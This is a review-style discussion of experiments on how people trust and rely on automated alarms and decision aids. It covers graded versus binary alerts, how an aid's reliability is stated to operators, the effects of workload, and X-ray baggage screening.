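The fourth state helped because it led people to ignore the weakest warnings almost completely, which brought them closer to the best policy. A participant who already followed that policy would gain nothing from the fourth state.

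Wiczorek and colleagues similarly suspected that their participants had turned the four states back into two, because they treated yellow warnings much like green lights and amber warnings much like alarms. If so, a binary system with a stricter threshold might work just as well. The same three researchers tested this with 60 students and another 100 containers, adding a binary system that gave an alarm only where the four-state system would have shown amber or red. About 69% of its alarms were correct.

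People did best with the stricter binary system. Everyone who used it made the same number of errors of each kind, apparently by acting on every alarm and assuming there was no fault when it was silent. Because they did not ignore its alarms, they missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the detector itself missed more. The four-state system led to better sensitivity than the original binary system, but the three-state system did not improve it significantly. Ten of the 14 people who used the four-state system ignored nearly all of its weakest warnings.

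This result complicates the case for likelihood alerts, because a likelihood display can look good when the binary display it is compared with has a badly chosen threshold. However, the stricter system did better under a scoring rule that made a missed fault no worse than a needless repair. Its threshold implies that it misses roughly seven faults in 30, so an engineer who regards a missed fault as a disaster would hesitate to install it. The students did not rate their trust, so it is unknown whether those who followed the stricter system faithfully also trusted it more.

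### Comparisons that found no benefit

In 2007, Wickens and Colcombe tested likelihood alerts in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and each pilot saw 80 in each of eight conditions over two days. Binary alerts warned of a conflict by colour or by voice. Likelihood alerts added a middle level for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, which were the hardest to judge. The second experiment used a lower threshold, which gave more false alarms and fewer misses. Neither experiment collected trust ratings.

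Likelihood alerts had no general benefit over binary alerts and made performance worse in some ways. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with likelihood alerts. Pilots responded to conflicts faster with them when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard, the opposite of the pattern expected from Sorkin and colleagues' results. In the second experiment, pilots also detected conflicts less accurately with likelihood alerts when tracking was hard.

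The make-up of the alerts may explain much of this. These figures follow from the counts that Wickens and Colcombe list:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| PPV of binary alerts | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| PPV of top-level likelihood alerts | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| PPV of middle-level likelihood alerts | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Total alerts, binary | 46 | 58 |
| Total alerts, likelihood | 58 | 62 |

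In the chemical plant, grading raised the positive predictive value of the top level from 0.43 to 0.88, which gave people a good reason to act on red alarms at once. In the cockpit, the top level was hardly more trustworthy than the binary alert it replaced, and pilots also had to deal with extra alerts that were right half the time. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the cockpit alerts were likelihood alerts, since their levels depended on how far away an aircraft would pass. The cockpit experiments are better evidence against adding an uninformative middle level than against grading in general.

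Colcombe also studied three-state alerts in four dissertation experiments that used a memory task as well as tracking. More false alarms made people worse at the other task, and likelihood alerts did not reduce the harm.

A different design leaves doubtful cases entirely to the person. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, asked 115 students to find an abnormal "cell" among five overlapping shapes shown for two seconds. Of the five groups of 23, one had no aid, one had a binary aid and three had graded aids. Each graded aid showed "abnormal" or "normal" when its confidence was high and a neutral message otherwise. All the aids had the same sensitivity (d′ = 2).

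| Aid | Trials with a judgement | Those judgements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 84% |
| Graded, narrow neutral band | 82% | 90% |
| Graded, medium neutral band | 64% | 94% |
| Graded, wide neutral band | 47% | 96% |

Students with aids did better than those without, but students with graded aids did not do significantly better than those with the binary aid (p = 0.15). Students with graded aids also agreed with their aid's correct judgements slightly more often, but this difference was not significant either.

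The neutral message left out useful information. Under the signal detection model behind these aids, the judgements that the widest neutral band suppressed would have been right about 73% of the time. A display reading "probably normal" would have given users that information. Swanson also describes an earlier baggage screening experiment by McCarley, in which people were more willing to use a graded aid than a binary one but preferred a graded aid that gave its judgement more often.

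Swanson is one of the few researchers here to look for changes over time, although only in performance and agreement. The aids were available for 150 trials, and the results for the last 50 followed the same pattern as in trials 26 to 150. Swanson infers that people used the aids in much the same way throughout. But the last 50 trials make up two-fifths of trials 26 to 150, so some similarity was inevitable. Comparing them with trials 26 to 75 would have been a better test.

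Other work has also found that extra detail does little for accuracy. Du and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Fletcher, Bartlett, Cockshell and McCarley in which people looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings on the display showed how likely a return was to be a target, but they did not seem to help people tell targets from noise. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, reports that people performed similarly with binary and graded cues, and well below what they could have achieved by efficiently combining the aid's judgements with their own. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tried to help people combine the two by changing how the aid presented its cues, but the format had no effect on people's dependence on the aid.

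### The subway X-ray experiment

Zhou's 2026 baggage experiment had a third display besides the binary and four-state ones. In this "automated decision" mode, the system dimmed and hid every image it classified as safe, so participants rechecked only the bags marked "Danger". Zhou left this mode out of the sensitivity analysis because it changed what participants could decide about, but included it in the trust ratings.

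With binary alerts, sensitivity rose with the detector's reliability, to a d′ of roughly 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8 at the three levels. These values exceeded the detector's own sensitivity by about 70%, 41% and 11%. With likelihood alerts, sensitivity was highest with the 80% detector and fell to 1.87 with the 90% detector, well below the detector's own 2.56. Sensitivity differed significantly between the two displays only with the 90% detector (p = 0.003).

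Each reliability group had only six people, but one confused participant could not have caused the drop at 90%. The average gap was nearly one unit of d′, so one person would have had to lose almost six units, far more than is plausible. Differences in skill between groups can't explain the drop either, because the same people used both displays. The peak at 80% is much less certain, because it depends on comparing different groups of six, and the effect of reliability with likelihood alerts was not significant (p = 0.23).

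The exclusions are another weakness. Zhou recruited 21 students and reports dropping one, yet analysed 18. Zhou dropped that student because he was less accurate than the detector, which Zhou took as a sign that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But the experiment examines whether people do worse than their aid, so this rule removes some of the cases it is meant to study.

Zhou suggests that when the detector is nearly always right, the extra labels lose their value and only create confusion. The first claim is doubtful. With the 90% detector, the less confident labels, "Warning" and "Possible safe", appeared on just 16 bags in 100, but those bags included six of the detector's ten errors. Someone who followed the confident labels and judged the other 16 bags correctly would have been right 96 times. The labels carried useful information that participants did not use, perhaps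 because they rarely saw the less confident ones.

People often make poor use of good aids even without graded labels. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and their performance with the aid consistently fell short of the best possible. Zhou's result is more puzzling, because the same six people did slightly better than the detector when it gave them binary alerts.

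The trust results are weaker than those for sensitivity. After each block of 100 images, participants rated the display on perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Zhou compared the three displays on all five scales in each reliability group, and only one of the 15 comparisons was significant, for perceived reliability with the 90% detector (p = 0.025). Fifteen independent tests would produce at least one significant result about half the time even if the displays made no difference.

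Taken at face value, the average ratings don't favour likelihood alerts overall. With the 70% detector, likelihood alerts were rated highest for competence, faith and perceived reliability. Binary alerts came first on all five scales at 80%, even though likelihood alerts produced their best sensitivity at that level, and the automated decision mode came first on all five at 90%. The ratings were taken only once, so they can't show a trend. In interviews at the end, however, people in the 90% group said that their confidence in the automated decision mode had grown as they saw it perform consistently. They were recalling this after 100 images, and that mode showed the least about the detector's confidence.

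### Trust in each level of alert

Likelihood alerts should help most when checking is possible but takes time or effort, because people can act on strong alerts without checking and check only the doubtful ones. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants did roughly this, but they made only about nine fewer checks per 100 containers because they still checked some of the red alarms. In Zhou's experiment, the X-ray image was always on the screen and there was no second task, so people had little to gain by checking less.

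Behaviour like this suggests that people trust some levels of alert more than others. In the Beta model described earlier, with a failure counting twice as much as a success, trust would approach 0.79 for the red alarms alone and 0.17 for the amber warnings alone. Someone who began at 0.50 for both would come to trust the alarms more and the warnings less, but might give the system as a whole the same rating throughout. None of these experiments collected separate trust ratings for each level after repeated use, so this divergence remains a conjecture.

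People may have trusted likelihood alerts more from the outset because of how they count errors. With the binary system, the detector made 40 errors in 100 containers: 39 false alarms and one missed fault. With the likelihood system, 37 of the 39 false alerts were only warnings that the molecular weight was "possibly too high". A person who doesn't regard such a warning as a mistake would count just three errors. Wiczorek and Manzey favour this explanation. Counting errors this way would make trust higher but wouldn't make it keep rising, since the proportion of apparent errors stays the same throughout.

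### Why people ignore weak warnings

The cry wolf effect persists when a designer grades the alerts. In the chemical plant, it moved from the alarms to the warnings. People who couldn't check ignored more alerts in total, acting on 47% of all likelihood alerts compared with about 70% of binary ones.

Ignoring a weak warning can be sensible. If an unnecessary action costs F points and a missed threat costs M, acting without checking is worthwhile only when

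PPV > F / (F + M).

When a missed fault and a needless repair cost the same, as in the plant, acting on a warning is worthwhile only if its PPV is above 0.5, so people were right to ignore warnings with a PPV of 0.18 or 0.29. If a missed fault cost ten times as much as a needless repair, the limit would be 0.09 and they should have acted on every warning. A habit of ignoring warnings would then be very costly, because half of all the faults (15 of 30) came with an amber warning in the three-state system.

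The label may encourage that habit. An operator who sees "caution" below a stronger "danger" level can easily read it as permission to wait, and that reading would have been right for about seven in ten of the plant's warnings. Rewording the label would not change the PPV. Making checks easy had a much larger effect. Participants who could open the picture checked 92% of the warnings that others mostly ignored. Their check was quick and conclusive, but Wiczorek and Manzey note that operators in real plants usually find the raw data harder to get and interpret.

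## Telling operators how often the aid is right

An organisation whose detector gives only binary alerts can still tell operators how often it is right in general. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, so telling them might spare them some slow learning. However, several very different percentages can truthfully describe the same detector.

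### Three ways to state reliability

Du and colleagues distinguish three kinds of figure: overall reliability, the predictive values (PPV and NPV), and the hit rate together with the correct rejection rate, which is the share of harmless cases in which the aid stays silent. For the two detectors in their drone experiment, the figures were:

| | 74% reliable detector | 90% reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
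| Overall reliability | 74% | 90% |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

An operator who has just heard an alert can directly use the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. Overall reliability is also easy to use, but it combines alerts and silences in one figure. Hit and correct rejection rates are harder to use because the first applies only when there is a threat and the second only when there isn't, and the operator doesn't yet know which is the case.

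Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport security officer. The detector sounds an alarm for 95% of bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags that don't, and 1% of bags contain a threat. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the bag contains a threat is only 16%, though the officer might think it is 95%. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and 95 of these set off the alarm. But 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, or 495, also set it off, so only 95 of the 590 alarms are real.

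Officers may misjudge how likely an alarm is to be correct because they don't know how common threats are, or because they know but leave it out of the calculation, an error called base rate neglect. They may also confuse the probability of an alarm when there is a threat with the probability of a threat when there is an alarm.

Du and colleagues expected overall reliability to be more useful than hit and correct rejection rates. In the airport, however, it would mislead the officer just as badly, because it is also 95%. When the hit and correct rejection rates are equal, overall reliability stays the same however rare threats are, while the predictive values change:

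| Share of bags with a threat | Overall reliability | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 89% | 97.8% |
| 1% | 95% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 99.995% |

This is also why hit and correct rejection rates are often the only figures available. A manufacturer can measure them once and print them in the manual, but somebody has to work out the predictive values for each place where the detector is used.

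The officer can't decide what to do from the PPV alone, either. Du and colleagues suggest that, if we ignore the harm from missing a threat, she needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But she can't tell which 16, because she learns from the PPV only how many of her searches will find something.

### Trust, reliance and scores with each kind of figure

Du and colleagues divided 60 students into three groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of figure. Every student used both detectors for 50 trials each, in varying order. Before starting, the students had to calculate their kind of figure from an invented example, and the experimenter explained it again until they got it right. The figure for the detector in use then stayed on the screen. The students were not told in advance that threats would occur in 30% of trials, but they received feedback after each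 trial.

| | Trust (0 to 100) | Blind compliance | Blind reliance | Total score per trial (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% detector, overall reliability | 53 | 32% | 47% | 10.6 |
| 74% detector, predictive values | 53 | 18% | 84% | 11.0 |
| 74% detector, hit and correct rejection rates | 59 | 33% | 38% | 9.9 |
| 90% detector, overall reliability | 77 | 58% | 80% | 12.2 |
| 90% detector, predictive values | 72 | 48% | 91% | 12.2 |
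| 90% detector, hit and correct rejection rates | 70 | 55% | 60% | 11.4 |

Students trusted the better detector more (p = 0.008), but the kind of figure had no significant effect on trust. Du and colleagues suggest that a single rating may be too crude to pick up a difference, or that students judged the detector by its performance, which was the same for everyone. The second explanation is plausible because students saw the result of every trial. Every student was given a figure, so the experiment can't show whether stating reliability raises or lowers trust compared with saying nothing.

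Some figures may make detectors easier to tell apart than others. Average trust in the two detectors differed by 23 points among students who were told the overall reliability, 18 among those told the predictive values and 11 among those told the hit and correct rejection rates. Du and colleagues report no test of this pattern, so it may be due to chance. They published only average ratings, so we can't tell from them how trust changed with experience.

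The clearest effect was on reliance. The 74% detector was silent in 26 of its 50 trials. Students told the predictive values accepted about 22 of these silences without checking, compared with 12 for students told the overall reliability and ten for those told the hit and correct rejection rates. The detector had missed a threat in only two of the 26 silent trials. Someone who applied the 74% figure to silences would expect a miss in one in four, and someone who mistook the correct rejection rate for the NPV would expect one in nearly a third of them, so both would check too often.

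Du and colleagues call the reliance of students who were given predictive values more appropriate because these students accepted the detector's silences at a rate closest to the NPV. This standard amounts to probability matching. Accepting every silence would probably have been better still, and these students came closest to that too. However, they followed the fewest alerts with both detectors, which put them furthest from the PPV, though the differences in compliance were not significant.

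The students' search accuracy was also much the same whichever figure they were given, between 84% and 86% with the worse detector and between 90% and 91% with the better one. The gain in total score came almost entirely from flying. Students who accepted the detector's silence more often spent less time looking at empty photographs and kept the drones steadier.

### The same experiment by halves

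Schuler reanalysed these data by comparing the first 25 trials with each detector with the last 25:

| Blind compliance | Overall reliability | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% detector | 0.31 to 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.17 | 0.34 to 0.31 |
| 90% detector | 0.59 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.52 |

With the 90% detector, compliance rose sharply among students shown predictive values and fell slightly among the others. Students shown predictive values were told that 78% of alerts were correct, while the others were shown an overall reliability of 90% or a hit rate of 93%. The lower number may have made them cautious at first, and they may have followed more alerts once they had seen how many were real.

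There are reasons to doubt this rise. It brought these students only to about the level of everyone else, and with 20 people in the group, four or five changing their habits would be enough to produce it. The number who blindly followed nearly every alert rose from two to six. Schuler found no significant overall change in compliance between the halves and reports no test of whether the groups changed differently. Students who used the 90% detector second had also already completed 50 trials with the 74% detector before their "first half" began.

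Individual strategies give stronger evidence that predictive values help people treat alerts and silences differently. In the last 25 trials with the 74% detector, 14 of the 20 students given predictive values accepted nearly every silence, and 11 checked nearly every alert. Only five of the students given hit and correct rejection rates accepted nearly every silence. The number in this group who checked nearly every silence rose from six in the first half to 11, so experience made them more suspicious of silences, even though silences were right 92% of the time.

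### Predictive values, frequencies or nothing

A frequency format gives counts, such as "40 of 60 alerts are correct", instead of a percentage. Schuler describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) in which 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies, which are counts that preserve how common the disease is. A review of 35 articles by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) also found that natural frequencies improve such judgements.

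Schuler ran the drone task with 78 students and 100 trials to test whether frequencies would help. One group of 26 learned the PPV and NPV as percentages, another learned them as frequencies, and the third learned neither value in advance. All three groups used a 70% reliable detector with a PPV of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75, and received feedback after every trial.

| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
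|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance, no information | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Blind compliance, predictive values | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Blind compliance, frequencies | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Blind reliance, no information | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Blind reliance, predictive values | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Blind reliance, frequencies | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

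Compliance rose to about the same level in all three groups. The informed groups seem to have reached it by the third quarter, while the uninformed group was still rising in the fourth. Schuler concludes that information made people adjust faster, but he reports no direct test of the difference in speed. In the third quarter, the informed groups' compliance was eight or nine points higher, with a standard error of roughly 11 points. The uninformed students also came from his earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the information.

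In the first quarter, students who knew the PPV followed alerts no more often than the uninformed group, and they took about as long to get most of the way to their final level. If students had held back only because they didn't know the PPV, the informed group should have started near that level. Much of the rise in compliance must therefore have another cause. Students may have been learning how many flying points they lost by checking, or waiting to see whether the stated PPV was true.

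Giving students frequencies may have increased their reliance. Those who got frequencies accepted about half of the silences from the start, compared with less than a third in the other two groups, but the overall effect of information on reliance was not significant (p = 0.13). Schuler reports that significantly more students with frequencies accepted nearly all silences. Adding up the counts from all four quarters reproduces his test result, but it counts each student four times. In the last quarter alone, ten of the 26 students with frequencies accepted nearly all silences, compared with five and four of 26 in the other groups, and this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

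Frequencies might help less here than they did for the physicians, because Schuler's students already had the predictive values. The physicians had to derive a predictive value, and counts made the arithmetic easier. A closer test would give operators hit and correct rejection rates in both formats.

Telling students how often the detector was right did not significantly affect their total scores, and in the last quarter the three groups' scores ranged only from 276 to 284. Schuler notes that his detector's accuracy was close to the level at which people are unsure whether to follow an aid or check it. Someone who knows that two in three alerts are real still has to decide whether checking is worthwhile. Informed students were also slightly more willing to ignore alerts without checking, which is worse than following them without checking when most alerts are real.

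Schuler gives no trust ratings for the reanalysis or the new experiment, so these results concern only behaviour. In the earlier experiment, the uninformed students' compliance rose considerably but their trust rose only a little, and we can't safely assume that the informed students' trust followed their behaviour more closely.

### True and false statements

Disclosure had a clearer benefit in a combat identification experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009). Participants decided whether a soldier was a friend or an enemy, either alone or with an aid that was 67% or 80% reliable. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Half of the participants were told how often an "unknown" soldier was a real target, and according to Schuler they relied on the aid more appropriately than the others. Du and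 colleagues report that disclosure also had a positive effect on trust.

Study design may partly explain the difference from Schuler's result. Wang and colleagues disclosed the one probability that was in doubt and used two aids that called for different degrees of caution, whereas Schuler's participants all had the same borderline detector. The way reliability is presented may also matter. In a follow-up by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its identification of the soldier than when it showed the two separately.

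Other experiments fit the view that the choice of figure matters, but they differ in too many ways to prove it. Du and colleagues describe one by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which participants searched 200 slides for a camouflaged soldier with an aid's help. Those who were then told how many errors the aid had made rated it more favourably than those who weren't, so a general figure can change opinions even after long experience. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants the aid's hit rate, described as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and saw no apparent benefit for trust or performance. But these descriptions were vague, and the uninformed comparison group came from an earlier experiment.

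Researchers can test how far experience can correct a stated reliability figure by giving operators a false one. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), Barg-Walkow and Rogers described a 75% reliable aid as 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Participants matched bar codes in a simulated warehouse while the aid helped them dispatch trucks, over two days in one experiment and four in another. At the start, they expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told.

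The effect of a false statement depended on whether it was too high or too low. After the first day, the estimates of people told that the aid was 90% reliable no longer differed significantly from its true reliability. People told 60% still underestimated it at the end of both experiments. Despite this lasting difference in belief, the groups differed little in how much they used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

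The Beta model of trust doesn't predict this asymmetry, because it gives the starting opinion less weight as evidence builds up. The model may not apply here, since perceived reliability is not the same as trust. Or people may notice failures more than successes, so that failures quickly correct an overestimate while successes do less to correct an underestimate. If so, an organisation that understates an aid's reliability to keep operators alert may find it hard to raise their opinion of the aid later.

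### With and without feedback

Telling operators the PPV is most useful before they have evidence of their own. Schuler's detector gave about 15 alerts in each quarter of the session, so a student who wasn't told the PPV could estimate it with a standard error of about 12 percentage points after the first quarter, which would fall to about six after the last.

Operators who receive no feedback can't catch up in this way. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied 70 participants who looked for mines in sonar images. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Participants did 100 trials with a version that gave false alarms in 12% of the images without a mine and 100 with a version that gave them in 24%. Both versions were right 83% of the time, because the one with more false alarms missed fewer mines.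 Participants never found out whether the aid or their own answers were right. The researchers told half of them the false alarm rate before each set of 100 trials.

The informed participants trusted the aid more (p = 0.040). They were about equally ready to report a mine with both versions, while uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. The information did not help participants distinguish mines from other objects.

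An accurate picture of the aid probably doesn't explain why participants' trust rose. According to the published script, they heard that the aid would give a false alarm in 12% or 24% of trials. Half of the trials contained a mine, so the true shares were 6% and 12%. Participants who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as they got, and they still trusted the aid more. Trust was also no lower with the version that gave more false alarms. Perhaps people trust an aid more when someone is open about its faults, whatever the exact numbers.

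The higher trust was not clearly justified either. Participants were right 84% of the time in their second block without the aid, and 81% or 82% of the time when they had it. Knocton and colleagues measured trust once after each block, so the higher ratings could reflect a better first impression or a slower loss of trust during the block.

People decide differently when they are told a probability than when they learn it from outcomes, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to warnings about fraudulent emails. Separating the effect of stated reliability from that of experience requires a design like that of *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, which varied both whether users knew the detector's reliability and whether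 they received feedback. The drone and sonar experiments each cover only half of this design, and they also differ in the task, the aid and the figure disclosed. Similarly, Jones and colleagues point out that earlier studies of persuasion by conversational AI had not systematically varied the assistant's stated or observed accuracy.

Many operators get feedback on alerts but not on silences. The airport officer opens only the bags that set off the alarm. After about 1,700 bags, she will have opened 100 and can estimate the PPV to within about four percentage points. But she gets almost no evidence that the detector's silences are right 99.95% of the time. Even if she opened the other bags, she would find only one missed threat in about 2,000. The NPV is therefore the figure she most needs to be told.

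She would also struggle to notice if that figure were wrong. If the share of bags with a threat rose from 1% to 5%, the detector would miss five times as many threats even if its hit rate stayed the same. Her only clue would be that a larger share of the alarms were real, which might lead her to trust the detector more.

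## How a demanding task changes trust and reliance

Work with an automated aid can be demanding in two ways. A heavy concurrent task, such as keeping a drone level, leaves operators less attention for checking the aid's judgements. When the judgement the aid helps with is itself hard, such as spotting a bomb hidden in a laptop, operators are less sure of their own answer and of whether the aid was wrong, even if they have nothing else to do. Both kinds of demand change how people respond to an aid, and a heavy concurrent task has lowered trust in several experiments. But nearly all of this evidence compares one trust rating under light demand with one under heavy demand, so it reveals little about how trust develops with experience.

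### A heavier concurrent task

In the chemical plant studies described earlier, people who could check the alarms ignored far fewer of them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, also found that this benefit depended on the workload from concurrent tasks, but not on how much effort a check took. People with more to do ignored more alarms. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, cite similar findings by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) and by McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011). In both studies, high workload strengthened the cry wolf effect, apparently because operators could not evaluate the aid's recommendations.

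A busy operator may ignore an alarm they think is probably true, so ignoring an alarm doesn't prove distrust. Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018), in *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, measured trust and eye movements directly in two experiments with a simulated cockpit. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square while watching engine gauges with help from a warning system that was 70% reliable. When the circle was harder to control, they looked at the gauges less and trusted the warning system less, although it was just as accurate. In the first experiment, the loss of trust statistically explained some of the loss of attention to the gauges, but the second did not reproduce this link. Lower trust may have led participants to look at the gauges less, or seeing less of the system may have lowered their trust.

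In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the result with 40 students, two of whom they later excluded. Each student did 20 minutes with easy tracking and 20 minutes with hard tracking. In each block the warning system gave 14 true alarms and six false ones and never missed a fault, so its "70% reliability" was its PPV (0.70), and its NPV was 1.00. The researchers falsely told half the students that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly.

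Three years later, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, added a fuel management task and doubled the number of alarms to 40 per block. They asked half of their participants to track better than they had in practice and allowed the other half to track slightly worse. They analysed the results of 34 people.

Both experiments used a trust questionnaire with separate parts for how well the aid performs, how well the person understands it, and how much faith the person has in it when unsure. The table gives average scores for the performance part, which run from 5 to 60:

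| | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, no threat of a repeat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| 2019, threat of a repeat | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| 2022, tracking less important | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| 2022, tracking has priority | 42.8 | 42.8 |

In the 2019 experiment, load had no overall effect on trust. Sato and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. The Bayes factor was 4.6 to 1 in favour of the threat changing how load affected trust. But the evidence was not convincing that higher load lowered trust without the threat (0.75 to 1) or raised it with the threat (1.9 to 1), so the paper's title overstates the results. The experiment was also a weak test of load, because students rated the workload of hard and easy tracking almost equally (51.7 and 49.8 out of 126).

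The 2022 experiment produced clearer differences in workload (77 compared with 66) and trust. Hard tracking lowered trust by five points among people who could let their tracking slip (16.6 to 1) but not at all among those who gave it priority. Scores for understanding of the aid were also lower under high load in both groups. However, a widely used 12-item trust checklist showed no convincing effect of load or priority. The 2022 paper states the 2019 result in reverse, saying that load lowers trust only when people perceive a high risk.

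Trust can also be higher under heavy load. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that people who worked with a robot reported more trust in it during high-load tasks than during low-load ones (p = 0.049). Results from a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money, also suggested more trust under high load. A robot that takes over part of a job may seem more valuable when there is more to do. The cockpit warning system, by contrast, created work because people had to reset it after every alarm, true or false.

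People under high load can also keep relying on a system they trust less. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) summarises earlier work that found this, including that of Biros and colleagues. It also describes an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) in which trust ratings fell as workload rose and people preferred to work by hand. A manager who tracked only how often staff used the system would notice the loss of trust in the second case but not in the first.

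### Harder judgements at the airport

Many airports make passengers take laptops out of their bags because electronics are harder to inspect among other belongings. Huegli and colleagues tested whether an explosives detector makes this unnecessary. They analysed the decisions of 98 professional screeners, who each judged 384 X-ray images in two blocks. One group saw electronics in separate trays and had no detector. The other two groups had a detector, and one saw electronics in trays while the other saw them inside bags. All 16 bombs were built into electronic devices. The detector marked 12 of them with a red frame, but it also marked 34 harmless images. Its overall reliability was 90%, with a PPV of 0.26 and an NPV of 0.99.

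| | Electronics in trays | Electronics inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners ignored | 87% | 92% |
| Bombs missed when the detector was silent | 60% | 82% |
| Harmless images cleared when the detector was silent | 91% | 97% |

These percentages imply that screeners found between eight and nine of the 16 bombs when the electronics were in trays and about six when they were inside bags. Searching every bag that set off the detector would have found 12, but it would have meant opening 46 bags in 384. Huegli and colleagues recommend doing this instead of letting screeners overrule the alarm on the screen.

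They argue that cluttered images made true alarms harder to recognise, which strengthened the cry wolf effect, and made the detector's misses harder to notice, which led to overreliance. Estimated roughly from the groups' average percentages, screeners' sensitivity (d′) in telling bombs from harmless electronics was about 1.3 in both groups after an alarm, and about 1.1 with trays and 1.0 with bags when the detector was silent. This suggests a simpler explanation, that screeners with cluttered images were mainly more reluctant to report a bomb, whether or not there was an alarm. In this experiment, answering "OK" more often automatically lowers compliance and raises reliance, even if the screener's attention to the detector doesn't change.

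The experiment had no group that inspected cluttered bags without a detector, so we cannot tell how much of this reluctance came from the images alone. Screeners still found guns in cluttered bags about as well as in trays, and knives slightly better, so they did not become reluctant about everything.

Trust ratings also predicted behaviour poorly in this experiment. Fifty-nine of the screeners with a detector filled in a trust questionnaire at the end, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with compliance (−0.11) or reliance (0.14). The researchers did not report whether trust differed between trays and bags.

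A wrong alarm can be especially harmful when the real threat is hard to see. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners each judged 534 images. Some alarms framed a harmless area of a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners missed more knives, which are harder to detect than guns, when the detector misdirected them this way. An operator who never learns of the missed knife has no reason to trust the detector less afterwards.

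### Novices, experts and self-confidence

The same task is harder for a novice than for a professional. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) showed 265 images to 30 certified screeners and 30 students, half of whom had an aid. The aid was 75% reliable and never missed a gun or knife, but it sometimes gave false alarms or framed the wrong object. Participants could turn it off or choose how precisely it located a suspected threat.

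| With the aid | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence (1 to 10) | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance | 96% | 88% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.33 | 1.49 |

The students were much less sure of themselves than the screeners, yet they agreed with the aid less often. Their trust in it did not differ significantly from the screeners'. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners could better judge the aid's accuracy and used it to confirm their own decisions.

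Skill alone could produce the same pattern. Compliance and reliance here mean only that a person's answer matched the aid's, and someone who is usually right will usually agree with an aid that is usually right. Judging from the groups without an aid, screeners cleared about 94% of harmless bags and students about 89%, almost the same as the reliance figures in the table. Unaided screeners found roughly 76% of the threats and unaided students 48%. The students may therefore have followed the aid more than the screeners did, even though they agreed with it less. The aid raised the students' sensitivity from 1.15 to 1.49 but hardly changed the screeners', which supports this interpretation.

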